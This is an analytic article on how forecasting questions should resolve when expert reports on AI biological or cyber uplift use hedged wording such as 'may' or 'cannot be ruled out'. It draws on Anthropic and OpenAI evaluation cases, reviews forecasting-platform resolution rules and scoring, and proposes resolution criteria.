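The model matched the experts on the first test, and nobody could tell whether it had matched them on the second. It did worse on the third, but that test is harder than some of the work a novice would need to do, so failing it proves little. The blog concluded only that these tests couldn't show o1-preview was safe, not that it was dangerous. OpenAI also argued, reasonably, that a model cannot replace hands-on laboratory skill, but it released the model before finishing the laboratory study that would have tested this argument. On this analysis, "we cannot rule out meaningful help" would have described the test results better than a flat denial.

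### When a failure to prove safety triggers safeguards

"Cannot be ruled out" would matter little if developers did nothing about it. It has practical force because some safety policies make the developer prove that a model is below the threshold. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the company had to make what it called "the required showing" before releasing a model with only its ordinary protections. It had to

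- make a compelling case that it had identified the most likely and most serious ways to misuse the model;
- run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills;
- show that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources could not draw those skills out of it;
- estimate informally how far further training and better techniques would improve the results before the next round of tests.

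Anthropic promised that if it could not do all this, it would act as though the model had passed the threshold. Precautionary classification means treating a model this way because its developer cannot show that it is below a danger threshold.

The policy gives the developer two courses of action for three states of knowledge.

| What the developer has established | Safeguards |
|---|---|
| The model is sufficiently far below the threshold | Ordinary |
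| Neither that it is below nor that it has passed | Stronger |
| The model has passed the threshold | Stronger |

Someone who sees only that a developer has applied the stronger safeguards can't tell which of the last two rows applies. A commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked how Anthropic distinguishes a model that has reached ASL-3 from one that it treats as if it had. Traders on the Manifold question about ASL-3 disagreed on the same point.

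The middle row can cover models that are not close to being dangerous. In a footnote to the policy, Anthropic expects that there may be "a substantial period" in which models are not demonstrably close to a threshold but it cannot rule out the risk to its own satisfaction. It also has to allow for techniques that could make a model more capable in the months after testing. "Cannot rule out" may therefore reflect doubts about the tests or future improvements, as well as about what the model can do today.

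Anthropic replaced this rule in February 2026. The new policy recommends that developers across the industry make "a strong argument" that their models will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm, so developers are still expected to argue for safety. Anthropic also still uses precautionary wording. In July 2026 it wrote of Claude Opus 5 that "we treat the model as having" the capabilities relevant to making known chemical and biological weapons. That describes how Anthropic handles the model, so a question asking whether Anthropic has said that Opus 5 has those capabilities should not resolve Yes on that sentence alone.

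These policies are voluntary, so the effect of "cannot rule out" depends on what the company's policy requires. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Daniell and colleagues, 2025) examines what the text of OpenAI's policy requires, encourages and allows, and argues that it does not guarantee any particular precaution. A forecaster should not assume that "cannot rule out" always leads to safeguards.

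### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4 shows that a developer may be unable to rule out a danger even when a test result is below the stated limit. In one trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

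| Group | Average score | Uplift over the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 times |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 times |

Anthropic had two limits for this trial. It believed that uplift of 5 times or more, or a raw gain of 0.8, would create significant additional risk, and that uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable. Opus 4's result was about half the upper limit and below the lower one, yet Anthropic called it "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3". It judged Sonnet 4 not to meet the bar.

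Random variation may explain this apparent inconsistency. The groups were small, so the true ratio could differ a good deal from 2.53. Suppose the ± figures are standard deviations among nine people in each group, the reading that makes the averages most precise. A rough 95% interval for the Opus 4 ratio then runs from about 1.8 to 3.6, so it extends well above the limit of 2.8. For Sonnet 4, the upper end is about 2.5, which is below the limit. If ruling out means showing that the true ratio is very unlikely to exceed 2.8, the trial rules this out for Sonnet 4 but not for Opus 4. Anthropic did not explain its decision this way, and if the ± figures are standard errors or confidence intervals, the trial alone would not rule it out for Sonnet 4 either.

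The upper limit is also flawed. If the highest possible score is 100%, the trial could have ruled out the danger but could not have shown that any model had crossed that limit. The control group scored 25%, so no group could have scored more than four times as high or 80 percentage points higher.

The trial also shows how vague "uplift" is. Opus 4 raised the average score a lot, but every participant's plan contained critical failures. If a critical failure means that the plan would not work, then no participant produced a workable plan, with or without AI. In that case, a resolver would find large uplift if better plans are enough to count, but none if the plans have to be workable.

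The other tests gave mixed results. On two long virology tasks, Anthropic treated a score below 50% as ruling out the danger and a score above 80% as ruling it in. Opus 4 scored 83% on one and 72% on the other. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5%, both in the undecided range, but Anthropic still judged it to be below the threshold overall. Opus 4 did better than experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, well short of Anthropic's limit of 27. Deloitte's testers thought that the model substantially increased the risk in certain parts of the process, but that it still made errors that would have stopped many attackers. Anthropic reached its conclusion by weighing all of these results, and the published limits alone were not enough to determine it.

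The stronger safeguards also did not depend entirely on the results, so the release of Opus 4 under ASL-3 was not strong evidence that the model was dangerous. After releasing its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had decided to apply the safeguards to its next most advanced model even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary, partly so that it could practise using them. Anthropic said at the time that its policy let it use a higher standard than it was sure it needed, and that it might remove the protections if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

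### GPT-6 Astra

The assessment of OpenAI's Astra model went from "cannot rule out" to a definite finding in 25 days. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on AI capabilities that could cause severe harm, covers cyber attacks as well as biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the Critical level for cyber attacks if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack from start to finish against well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

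After several days of internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it "cannot rule out" that Astra was at this level (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It tightened its security controls, extended its monitoring and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI also said it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required.

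OpenAI then described the same judgment in other words. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) referred to preliminary evidence that Astra "may meet" the Critical threshold. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* (2026) described the earlier assessment as finding that Astra "might reach" that level. All three phrases assert only that reaching the threshold is possible. A resolver who ranked "may meet" above "cannot rule out" would infer that OpenAI had become more worried between 7 and 18 August, but the change in wording is not good evidence of that.

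In its September announcement, OpenAI said it now believed Astra met the threshold. By then, it had gathered more evidence. Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws during training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent ones. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Working with experts, Astra also built a chain of attacks that broke out of a well-protected browser, and another that took full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account. Two days after the announcement, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called Astra its first model to reach the Critical level.

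Even without the hedge, the wording still includes vague size words. The first condition requires attacks on "many" systems, but the examples from the expert assessments in the September announcement concern one browser and one operating system. OpenAI may have had more evidence, or it may have relied on the second condition. Either way, a resolver could accept that OpenAI had made the statement without deciding whether the examples amount to "many".

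Suppose a forecasting question had asked whether OpenAI would say by 31 August that one of its models had reached the Critical level. A resolver who required a definite statement would have answered No, and one who counted "cannot rule out" would have answered Yes. With a deadline of 30 September, both would have answered Yes. A question about whether a model had reached that level by 31 August is harder to resolve, because Astra may already have had the capability when OpenAI wrote that it could not rule it out.

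### Why one such case gives no probability

Astra is only one case, so it is weak evidence that "cannot rule out" means "probably yes". If we start by assuming that every rate of confirmation is equally probable, one confirmation in one case gives an estimate of (1 + 1) ÷ (1 + 2), or 67%, with a 95% interval from 16% to 99%. The estimate also assumes that later cases will resemble Astra, which is doubtful. OpenAI used the phrase after its model had done very well on tests, and kept testing for weeks. Another developer might use it because its tests are poor, and might lose interest in settling the matter once the safeguards are in place. Claude Opus 4 counts as neither a confirmation nor a refutation, because Anthropic used the phrase without having determined the model's status.

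A more useful question is how often a developer fails to rule out models that are below the threshold. Let *p* be the probability, before the tests, that the model is above the threshold, and let *f* be the share of models below it that the developer cannot rule out. If the developer never wrongly rules out a model that is above the threshold, the probability after a "cannot rule out" statement is *p* ÷ (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *f*).

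| Models below the threshold that the developer fails to rule out (*f*) | Probability if *p* was 10% | Probability if *p* was 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53% | 81% |
| 50% | 18% | 46% |
| 90% | 11% | 32% |

In this table, the same phrase is compatible with probabilities from 11% to 81%. It hardly changes the estimate when it comes from a very cautious developer, which clears almost no models, but it is a serious warning from a developer that can usually clear a harmless model. The footnote in Anthropic's 2025 policy suggests a fairly high *f*, although the company cleared Sonnet 4 when it failed to clear Opus 4, so *f* was not close to 100%. Outsiders have little other evidence about *f*.

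A published standard of proof would help somewhat. If body X announced that it rules out uplift only when it puts the probability below 5%, then "we cannot rule out meaningful uplift" would mean that it puts the probability at 5% or more. The phrase would then be a calibrated term of a kind, but its range of 5% to 100% would be too wide to resolve a Yes-or-No question with a 50% threshold.

Developers can also give a number. According to Planned Obsolescence, Anthropic estimated a 30% chance that Claude 3, a model from 2024, would cross its "Yellow Line" within three months. The Yellow Line was an early-warning level that required harder tests, so forecasters can infer little from the estimate about the danger threshold itself. But it gives them explicit odds of crossing the Yellow Line, unlike the phrase "cannot rule out".

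## Rules for turning a phrase into a resolution

Because "may" and "cannot be ruled out" don't state a probability, a question writer has to decide before the report appears how each phrase will resolve the question. Metaculus' *Question checklist* advises writers to avoid questions that depend on a person or group saying particular words, and otherwise to check that the words are "formal or well-defined terms". A question about what body X will write has to depend on words, so its writer can wait for a formal act, set a threshold on body X's own probability scale, use a table to convert phrases into fractions, or appoint a panel to read the text.

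### Resolving on a formal act

A formal act is a step that an organisation takes under published definitions, such as assigning an AI model to a risk level. The resolver finds the document in which the organisation assigns the level, checks whether it matches the level named in the question, and resolves Yes or No. The resolver ignores hedges in the surrounding text, so the rule works even if the organisation never uses a calibrated term. Examples are Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st*, which concerns a "High" rating for CBRN risk, and the question about when Google will first report CBRN uplift level 1.

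When this rule fails, it is usually because people learn less from the act than the question writer hoped. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* calls a question misaligned if "the letter of the question diverges from the spirit", but accepts a substitute that gives substantial information about what the writer cares about. A danger rating is a good substitute if the developer assigns it only after demonstrating the danger. It is a much poorer one if the developer can assign it as a precaution, which is why traders argued over Manifold's question about ASL-3. A writer who uses this rule should specify whether a precautionary classification counts.

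An organisation may also not publish its ratings. The creator of Manifold's question about end-to-end plans for bioweapons thought ASL-3 and OpenAI's "High" rating were roughly equivalent to what he was asking about, but wasn't sure the companies would disclose which levels their models had reached. If they don't, a question about a public rating resolves No regardless of what the models can do.

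The rule works for body X only if it assigns ratings. For example, if each of its reports ended with a table that rated novice uplift as "not found", "possible" or "demonstrated", the question could be whether the next report will rate it as "demonstrated". The resolver could then ignore every "may" in the text.

### Setting a threshold on the source's scale

Under a threshold rule, the resolver finds the probability term in the sentence about the event and checks whether it is at least as strong as the term in the criteria. If the threshold is "likely" and the report follows ICD 203, the question resolves Yes for "likely", "very likely" and "almost certain", and No for "roughly even chance" and everything below it.

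The writer can state the threshold as a word or a number. A word is easier to check, but its meaning depends on the scale. A number avoids that problem if the criteria explain how to compare it with a band, for example by requiring the whole band to lie above 50%. "Likely" passes this test on the American, British and IPCC scales, as does the IPCC's "more likely than not", but "roughly even chance" fails because its band starts at 45%. With a threshold of 60%, "likely" would still pass in an IPCC report but would fail in American and British reports, where its band starts at 55%.

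This rule doesn't work when the report contains no calibrated term, because a word like "may" has no probability band to compare with the threshold. The words "likely or stronger" imply a No, but somebody will argue that "could well" is as strong as "likely", so the criteria should state the default explicitly. They should also say that an unhedged statement counts as a Yes, even though it contains no term from the scale.

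### Converting phrases into fractions

For a fractional resolution, the question writer publishes a table that gives each term a value between 0 and 1, and the resolver settles the question at the value for the term the report uses. The obvious choice for each value is the midpoint of the term's probability band.

| ICD 203 term | Band | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | 3% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 12.5% |
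| Unlikely | 20–45% | 32.5% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 67.5% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | 87.5% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | 97% |

If the authors followed the scale, these values differ from their estimate by at most 12.5 percentage points. The values also preserve the difference between a 3% and a 30% chance of a disaster, which is lost with a threshold at "likely".

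The IPCC's probability bands are nested, so a question writer also has to choose which range to use for a term. "Likely" covers 66–100%, with a midpoint of 83%. But authors who were sure that the probability was above 90% would have written "very likely", so the question writer could reasonably use 66–90%, with a midpoint of 78%. Either value is defensible as long as the table gives it in advance.

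A lookup table typically fails by assigning a probability that the source never gave. For "may", a question writer could take 50% from Wark's survey or something below 40% from everyday speech, while Kent gives no value. Whichever the writer picks, forecasters end up predicting the writer's table instead of body X's judgment. The writer should assign no value to statements that something is merely possible, and should state how the question resolves if the source makes one. If the rules don't cover such statements, a resolver on a site that allows percentages may invent a value.

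Manifold's *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?* argues that when something partly or ambiguously happened, the creator can decide that it "counts as 75% YES" and resolve there. This works well if a report meets all but one of a question's conditions. "May provide meaningful uplift" is a different case, because body X has made a complete statement, though a hedged one. A comment on the same page suggests that if a market depends on its creator's opinion and the creator has disappeared, it should settle at the probability that the creator would have resolved Yes. For "may provide", that figure would measure how people expect the creator to read the phrase, not how probable body X thinks uplift is.

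### Appointing a panel with a codebook

A codebook is a written guide that defines each category and gives examples, so that different people sort texts in the same way. Each panel member reads the passage in context, assigns it to a category without consulting the others, and then compares answers with them. The resolution criteria list the outcome for each category.

A panel of readers is the best way to resolve a question about a report that has no calibrated terms, because the readers can use context to decide whether "may" describes a bare possibility, an ability or variation between people. They still can't recover odds the report doesn't give, so the codebook needs a category for statements without odds.

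The voting rule also affects how often a panel reaches the right answer. Suppose there are two categories and each of three readers independently has an 85% chance of choosing the right one. A majority will be right about 94% of the time. A panel that must be unanimous will be right 61% of the time, wrong in fewer than one case in 200, and undecided in the remaining 38%. Unanimity therefore suits a panel that can annul the question, while a panel that has to reach an answer should use a majority. In practice the readers' mistakes will not be independent, especially if they all follow the same news about AI, so a majority of three will improve on a single reader by less than the 9 percentage points calculated here.

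Panels fail most often when readers let their own views about AI influence how they read the text. Choosing readers who have not forecast on the question helps prevent this. The writer can also test the codebook on body X's earlier reports before the question opens. If three readers disagree about the old sentences, they will probably disagree about the new one, and the writer still has time to improve the definitions.

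### What the platforms allow

A yes-or-no question on Metaculus cannot resolve to a fraction. A writer who wants a number can ask a numeric question, such as what probability body X will give, and include a table in the criteria that assigns a value to each phrase. Bosse and colleagues put Metaculus' historical annulment rate at about 8%, all causes combined. In the sample of their own questions that a human checked, all three that needed annulment lacked a usable data source, and none depended on interpreting a hedge.

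Metaculus reserves Resolution Councils for questions that it thinks could be among the top 1% for impact. A council chooses the resolution that best fits the question and its criteria, but without a codebook its members have to decide for themselves what "may" means in an expert's statement.

Metaculus administrators can clarify a question after it opens, but they do so mainly in its early days, when a change affects few forecasts. After the question closes, they require stronger evidence for complaints about wording that nobody had queried before. A forecaster who notices that the criteria don't cover "cannot rule out" should therefore say so early. The clarification has to go into the resolution criteria because administrators give them priority over the background text.

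On Manifold, market creators can use their own judgment. They can resolve a yes-or-no market to a percentage, which Manifold calls PARTIAL, but Manifold recommends a full Yes or No unless they have a good reason. As of April 2026, only moderators and staff could cancel a market by resolving it N/A, and Manifold told creators not to count on that. Creators therefore shouldn't write "annul if the wording is unclear" into their criteria.

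Under Manifold's guidance, moderators first try to get the creator to resolve a market whose criteria are unclear. If that fails, they resolve it N/A unless three moderators agree unanimously that the case leans far enough towards one reading. If the creator has chosen a reading that is defensible, "even if poorly", moderators may comment but may not overrule it, so the creator's reading of a hedged statement is close to final.

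Prediction markets that trade in money tend to split the payout when the answer is unclear, because they have to pay somebody. On Polymarket, a cryptocurrency market, anyone can propose an outcome by posting a bond, typically $750, and others then have two hours to dispute it. After a second dispute, the outcome is decided by a vote among holders of the token of UMA, the service Polymarket uses to settle its markets. As of May 2026, Polymarket's *Resolution* page listed "Unknown/50-50" as a possible result of that vote, in which case each Yes token and each No token pays $0.50. Under UMA's *UMIP 107 -Add `YES_OR_NO_QUERY` as a supported price identifier*, the data submitted with the question sets the value for an undeterminable answer, so the split need not be even.

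A 50-50 resolution divides the money equally and doesn't mean the odds were even. It gives some traders a reason to argue that a report is unclear. For example, someone who bought Yes tokens at 10 cents loses 10 cents on each if the market resolves No, but gains 40 cents on each if the voters choose 50-50.

Kalshi, an American exchange for event contracts, amended its rules in 2024 so that it can set "a fair payout allocation" between the two sides when missing data or another contingency leaves the outcome undetermined. According to DeFi Rate's *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)*, it can also settle at the last traded price, and a committee of its board can make binding decisions. Kalshi used the last traded price to settle a contract with about $21.7 million in trading whose terms had an exception for deaths. DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule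 in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash* describes the general rule for such deaths that Kalshi then filed in March 2026.

The last traded price would be a poor way to settle a question about a hedged report, because it reflects traders' expectations rather than body X's estimate. Before publication, traders are predicting what body X will write, and afterwards they are predicting how the exchange will interpret it.

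### No, annulment or a separate outcome

If body X writes "may provide meaningful uplift" and gives no odds anywhere, the simplest rule is to resolve No. A Yes then always means that body X made a finding. The drawback is that "we cannot rule out meaningful uplift" and "we found no evidence of meaningful uplift" both lead to No, so people who see only the result may be more reassured than they should be.

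Annulment protects forecasters from a bad score when they have read the question reasonably. This justifies annulment when nobody expected the phrase, but anyone who has read an expert report on AI should expect "may". Metaculus also warns against questions whose only realistic results are Yes and annulment, because they produce biased forecasts and bad incentives. A question that is annulled whenever body X hedges would come close to this if body X rarely writes a flat denial.

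A separate "bare possibility" outcome records that a report raised a possibility, which a No resolution would not show. On Manifold, the question writer can create a multiple-choice market in which the answers' probabilities add up to 100%. On Metaculus, he can group two yes-or-no questions, one about a finding and one about a bare possibility, but Metaculus does not require the forecasts in a group to be consistent with each other. The drawback is that he must also define the difference between a report that raises the possibility of uplift and one that merely mentions the subject.

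A separate outcome for statements that an event is merely possible seems best where the platform supports it. On a yes-or-no question, such a statement should count as No. The question writer should annul the question only for events he couldn't foresee, such as body X closing down.

### A live question that requires an explicit statement

Manifold's question about CBRN uplift for people with a high-school education has careful criteria but no rule for hedged statements. In September 2025 it had six traders and stood at 70%. An official statement can resolve the question Yes only if it comes from the British or American AI safety institute, the International AI Safety Report or the Frontier Model Forum (an industry group) and says "explicitly" that AI "has materially lowered barriers" for non-experts.

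The word "explicitly" prevents a resolver from piecing together a finding from scattered remarks, but it doesn't address probability. "AI has probably lowered barriers materially" is an explicit statement of a probability, and the criteria don't specify whether it counts. The International AI Safety Report 2026 has since provided a harder case, the statement that AI systems "can lower existing expertise barriers". A strict resolver would reject this because "can" describes an ability, while the question asks what AI "has" done, and because the sentence lacks "materially". A lenient resolver could argue that a system that can lower barriers and is already in public use has lowered them. The strict reading fits the wording better, but the question's author could choose the lenient one, and Manifold's moderators would probably let it stand.

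The other routes to resolution are also ambiguous. Under one, a peer-reviewed study in a prestigious venue can resolve the question if it has "extensive evidence" of uplift for non-experts from at least two AI models. If a journal such as *Nature* published a study like that of Zhang, Knight and colleagues, traders would have to argue about whether solving biology problems at a computer is a CBRN capability.

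The title is also narrower than the criteria. It refers to people with a high-school education, but the routes through official statements and prestigious studies mention only non-experts, who could have a degree in another subject. Metaculus' *Question writing* guide recommends that a title match the resolution conditions, so that nobody misunderstands how the question might resolve. The criteria also use the name "UK Frontier AI Safety Institute", while the question's background section uses "UK AI Security Institute". This is unlikely to mislead anyone, but a body can change its task as well as its name over four years, and the criteria have no clause about successors.

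The author has offered to update the criteria. The most useful addition would be a sentence specifying how the question resolves for "may", "can" and "likely".

### Details to settle before the question opens

Parallel Forecast's *Best practices for question writing* distinguishes ambiguity, where a term can have many meanings, from underspecification, where the criteria leave something out. Defining "meaningful" removes an ambiguity, but most of the remaining problems with expert reports come from underspecification.

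The criteria should name the probability scale that body X publishes or cites in its report. If the report cites a scale, the criteria should specify the version cited, because the British bands have changed over time. If body X uses no scale, the resolver shouldn't borrow one. The resolver can still count a plain "likely" as a Yes when the threshold is 50%, since hardly anyone uses the word for something they expect not to happen, but not when the threshold is 66%.

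Synonyms need a closed list. ICD 203 and the British yardstick supply some pairs, such as "likely" and "probable", and the writer can add "probably" and "we expect". The list should exclude comparisons. "AI makes a successful attack more likely" describes a change and is true even if the chance rises from 1% to 2%. (A program that searches the text for "likely" will also stop at "unlikely".)

When a statement stacks hedges, the resolver should ignore an introductory verb, as Kent recommended, and read "we believe it is likely" as "it is likely". If a possibility word governs the whole sentence, the resolver should treat the statement as a possibility. For example, "It is possible that meaningful uplift is already likely" commits body X only to a possibility.

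The criteria have to define which systems the question covers. A conditional statement such as "without safeguards, AI systems are likely to provide meaningful uplift" is little evidence about the products people can use, unless body X adds that novices can download such systems or easily defeat the safeguards. The criteria also have to specify whether the systems must already exist, since "if progress continues, the next generation is likely to provide uplift" is about future systems.

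When a statement gives both a likelihood and a confidence level, the simplest rule is to resolve the question on the likelihood alone, since requiring a minimum confidence level would add a second scale. Statements with only a confidence level are harder to resolve. "AI assistance provides meaningful uplift (medium confidence)" asserts that uplift exists, so Yes seems fair. With low confidence, the same sentence makes a much weaker claim, and No seems fairer. Others could reasonably draw the line elsewhere.

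A report's summary may make a stronger or weaker claim than the chapter behind it. The resolver should use the summary, because more of the people responsible for the report will have read it closely, and turn to the chapter only if the summary doesn't address the question. If any sentence in the report could trigger a Yes, there would be a serious risk of one badly worded sentence resolving the question wrongly. Suppose a long report mentions novice uplift in ten places, and each mention has an independent 5% chance of being stronger than body X intended. The chance that at least one is too strong is about 40%.

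Both the report and the definitions behind it can be revised. Manifold's question *Which High-risk threshold as defined by OpenAI will be reached first* uses OpenAI's definitions as of 19 December 2023. This keeps the question stable, but OpenAI has since rewritten its framework and may never report against the old definitions. For the report itself, a cut-off date is enough. Under Kalshi's terms for some sports contracts, a league's decision to change a result counts only if it comes before the contract's expiry date.

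Finally, the criteria should count only the view that body X presents as its own, not minority notes from dissenting panel members or statements that the report merely quotes from other organisations. If the report says only that its experts disagree about uplift, body X has stated no view and the question should resolve No.

### Proposed criteria for the running example

The criteria and table below are an original proposal, and no platform or expert body has adopted them. They combine a threshold rule with a small panel, because body X might or might not use a scale. The revised question reads:

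"Will body X's next report state that AI systems available to the public give novices meaningful uplift towards a biological weapon?"

1. **Report.** The next report is the first full assessment of AI that body X publishes after the question opens and before 1 January 2028. Press releases, interim updates and speeches do not count. If body X publishes no such assessment in that period, the resolver annuls the question.
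2. **Uplift.** A novice is someone without university training in biology or a related laboratory science. Uplift is meaningful if body X calls it meaningful, significant, substantial or material, or reports that AI raises novices' success rate by at least half compared with the internet alone. Body X must itself connect the uplift to acquiring, making or using a biological weapon.
3. **Systems.** The statement must concern systems that the public can use when the report appears, with their safeguards as they work in practice. A statement about systems without safeguards counts only if body X also says that novices can obtain such systems or defeat the safeguards.
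4. **Passage.** The report's summary decides. If it does not address novice uplift, body X's overall conclusion in the main text decides. Dissents and quotations from others do not count.
5. **Threshold.** The question resolves Yes if body X states the uplift as a fact, describes it as an ability of the systems, or gives it a probability wholly above 50%. Terms have the meaning in the scale that the report publishes or cites. If there is no scale, "likely", "probable", "probably", "we expect" and stronger forms of them count as above 50%.
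6. **Hedges.** Introductory verbs such as "we believe" have no effect. A statement that uplift is possible, without odds, resolves No. If the passage contains both a probability and a bare possibility, the probability decides.
7. **Confidence.** A confidence level does not change the result if the passage gives a probability. A statement of fact or ability with low or very low confidence resolves No.
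8. **Revisions.** Corrections that body X publishes within 14 days count, and later ones do not.
9. **Resolver.** Three named readers who have not forecast on the question apply these rules separately, and the majority decides. If at least two of them find that the rules do not cover the passage, the resolver annuls the question.

The table applies these rules to ten phrases. Its third column is for platforms that allow a separate outcome for bare possibilities.

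| Wording in the report | Yes-or-no question | Question with three outcomes | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AI assistance provides novices with meaningful uplift" | Yes | Yes | Statement of fact |
| "AI systems can provide novices with meaningful uplift" | Yes | Yes | Statement of ability |
| "Meaningful uplift is likely (low confidence)" | Yes | Yes | The probability decides |
| "There is a roughly even chance of meaningful uplift" | No | No | Not wholly above 50% |
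| "There is a realistic possibility of meaningful uplift" | No | No if the report cites the British yardstick, otherwise bare possibility | The yardstick's band ends below 50% |
| "AI assistance may provide meaningful uplift" | No | Bare possibility | No odds |
| "We cannot rule out meaningful uplift" | No | Bare possibility | No odds |
| "Without safeguards, meaningful uplift is likely" | No, unless novices can get such systems | No, with the same exception | Concerns other systems |
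| "AI assistance provides modest uplift" | No | No | Too small, unless a reported figure meets rule 2 |
| "We found no evidence of meaningful uplift" | No | No | No statement of uplift |

The row for "can" is the most open to dispute. Some authors use "can" as loosely as "may", and a single "can" used that way in a summary would resolve the question as Yes even though body X didn't intend that. The panel should therefore check whether the passage describes something systems did in a test. If it doesn't, and replacing "can" with "might" wouldn't change the meaning, the readers should treat the statement as only a possibility.

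## How each rule changes the probability a forecaster should report

The probability a forecaster should report depends on how the question resolves, as well as on what she expects body X to write. With the same beliefs, she should report 20% if the question has a threshold at "likely" and about 45% if it resolves to the midpoint of the probability band the report uses.

### Scoring a forecast against a fraction

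A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2004) calls a rule strictly proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting what she believes. The most familiar example is the Brier score, which *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) defines as the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with Yes counted as 1 and No as 0. Lower scores are better, so a forecast of 20% scores 0.04 if the answer is No and 0.64 if it is Yes.

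The same formula works when a question settles at a fraction. Let *p* be the forecast and *q* the value at which the question settles, anywhere from 0 to 1. The score is (*p* − *q*)². The forecaster doesn't know *q* in advance, but she can work out its expected value *m*, which is the average of the possible values weighted by how probable she thinks each one is. Her expected score is then

E[(*p* − *q*)²] = *p*² − 2*pm* + E[*q*²] = (*p* − *m*)² + (E[*q*²] − *m*²).

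The last bracket is the variance of *q*, which measures how far *q* is likely to be from *m*. Her forecast doesn't affect the variance, so she can only minimize (*p* − *m*)², which is zero when she reports *m*.

The logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. Its penalty is −ln *p* after a Yes and −ln(1 − *p*) after a No. When a question resolves to a fraction *q*, the natural extension is to weight these two penalties by *q* and 1 − *q*. The weighted penalty is linear in *q*, so its expected value is −*m* ln *p* − (1 − *m*) ln(1 − *p*). The slope with respect to *p* is (*p* − *m*) ÷ (*p*(1 − *p*)), which is negative when *p* is below *m* and positive when *p* is above it. The expected penalty is therefore lowest at *p* = *m*, as with the Brier score.

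Some reasonable-looking scores reward a forecast other than *m*, the average of *q*. If a site used the distance between *p* and *q* without squaring it, the best forecast would be the median of *q*, which can be far from *m*. On a prediction market, a share that pays *q* dollars is worth *m* dollars on average, so a trader who doesn't mind risk should buy below *m* and sell above it.

### The same beliefs under two rules

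Under a threshold rule, *q* can only be 1 or 0, so *m* is the chance that the source uses a strong enough term. Under fractional resolution, *m* is the expected value of the probability that the question's table assigns to the source's term.

Suppose that body X follows ICD 203 and that the forecaster expects one of three terms for meaningful uplift.

| Term in the report | Forecaster's probability | Value with a threshold at "likely" | Value at the band's midpoint |
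|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | 50% | 0 | 0.325 |
| Roughly even chance | 30% | 0 | 0.50 |
| Likely | 20% | 1 | 0.675 |
| **Best forecast** | | **20%** | **about 45%** |

The fractional forecast is 0.5 × 0.325 + 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.675 = 0.4475. Each forecast is correct for its own question, but a journalist who reported the threshold forecast as "a 20% chance that AI gives novices meaningful uplift" would give less than half the probability the forecaster expects body X to state.

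The threshold forecast also doesn't reflect how probability is divided among the terms below the threshold. If the forecaster decided that body X would never write "roughly even chance" and moved that 30% to "unlikely", the threshold forecast would stay at 20% while the fractional forecast fell to 39.5%. Someone certain that body X will write "unlikely" should report 0% on the threshold question, even though "unlikely" in ICD 203 can mean a chance as high as 45%. But if a government has promised to act once body X calls uplift "likely", its officials need the 20% threshold forecast, and the 45% fractional forecast is of little use to them.

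Scores from the two kinds of question are not comparable. A forecaster who reports the best number in each case can expect a Brier score of 0.16 on the threshold question and about 0.019 on the fractional one. Her fractional score is lower because that question can't settle very far from 45%, not because she is more skilful. Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, note that comparing average scores normally makes sense only for people who forecast on the same questions. This advice is especially relevant to a tournament that mixes the two rules. Under the logarithmic score, if body X is certain to write "roughly even chance" and the forecaster correctly reports 50%, she still gets a penalty of 0.69, the same as for reporting 50% on a coin toss.

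### Putting a value on "cannot be ruled out"

Now suppose there is a 40% chance that body X gives no odds and writes only that meaningful uplift "cannot be ruled out". The three calibrated terms keep their relative weights and share the remaining 60%, so they contribute 0.6 × 0.4475 = 0.2685 to a fractional forecast. The contribution from the 40% case depends on how the question treats "cannot be ruled out".

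| Treatment of "cannot be ruled out" | Best forecast |
|---|---|
| Fractional, phrase set at 0.01 | 27% |
| Fractional, phrase set at 0.05 | 29% |
| Fractional, phrase set at 0.50 | 47% |
| Fractional, phrase annuls the question | 45% |
| Threshold at "likely", phrase counts as No | 12% |
| Threshold at "likely", phrase counts as Yes | 52% |
| Threshold at "likely", phrase annuls the question | 20% |

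A question writer could defend any of the three fractions. The phrase excludes only impossibility, which might suggest 0.01. If the writer assumes that experts rule something out once its probability falls below 5%, 0.05 is the lowest value consistent with the phrase. People often choose 0.50 when they have no idea how likely something is. None of these figures comes from body X. Moving from the lowest to the highest raises the forecast by nearly 20 points.

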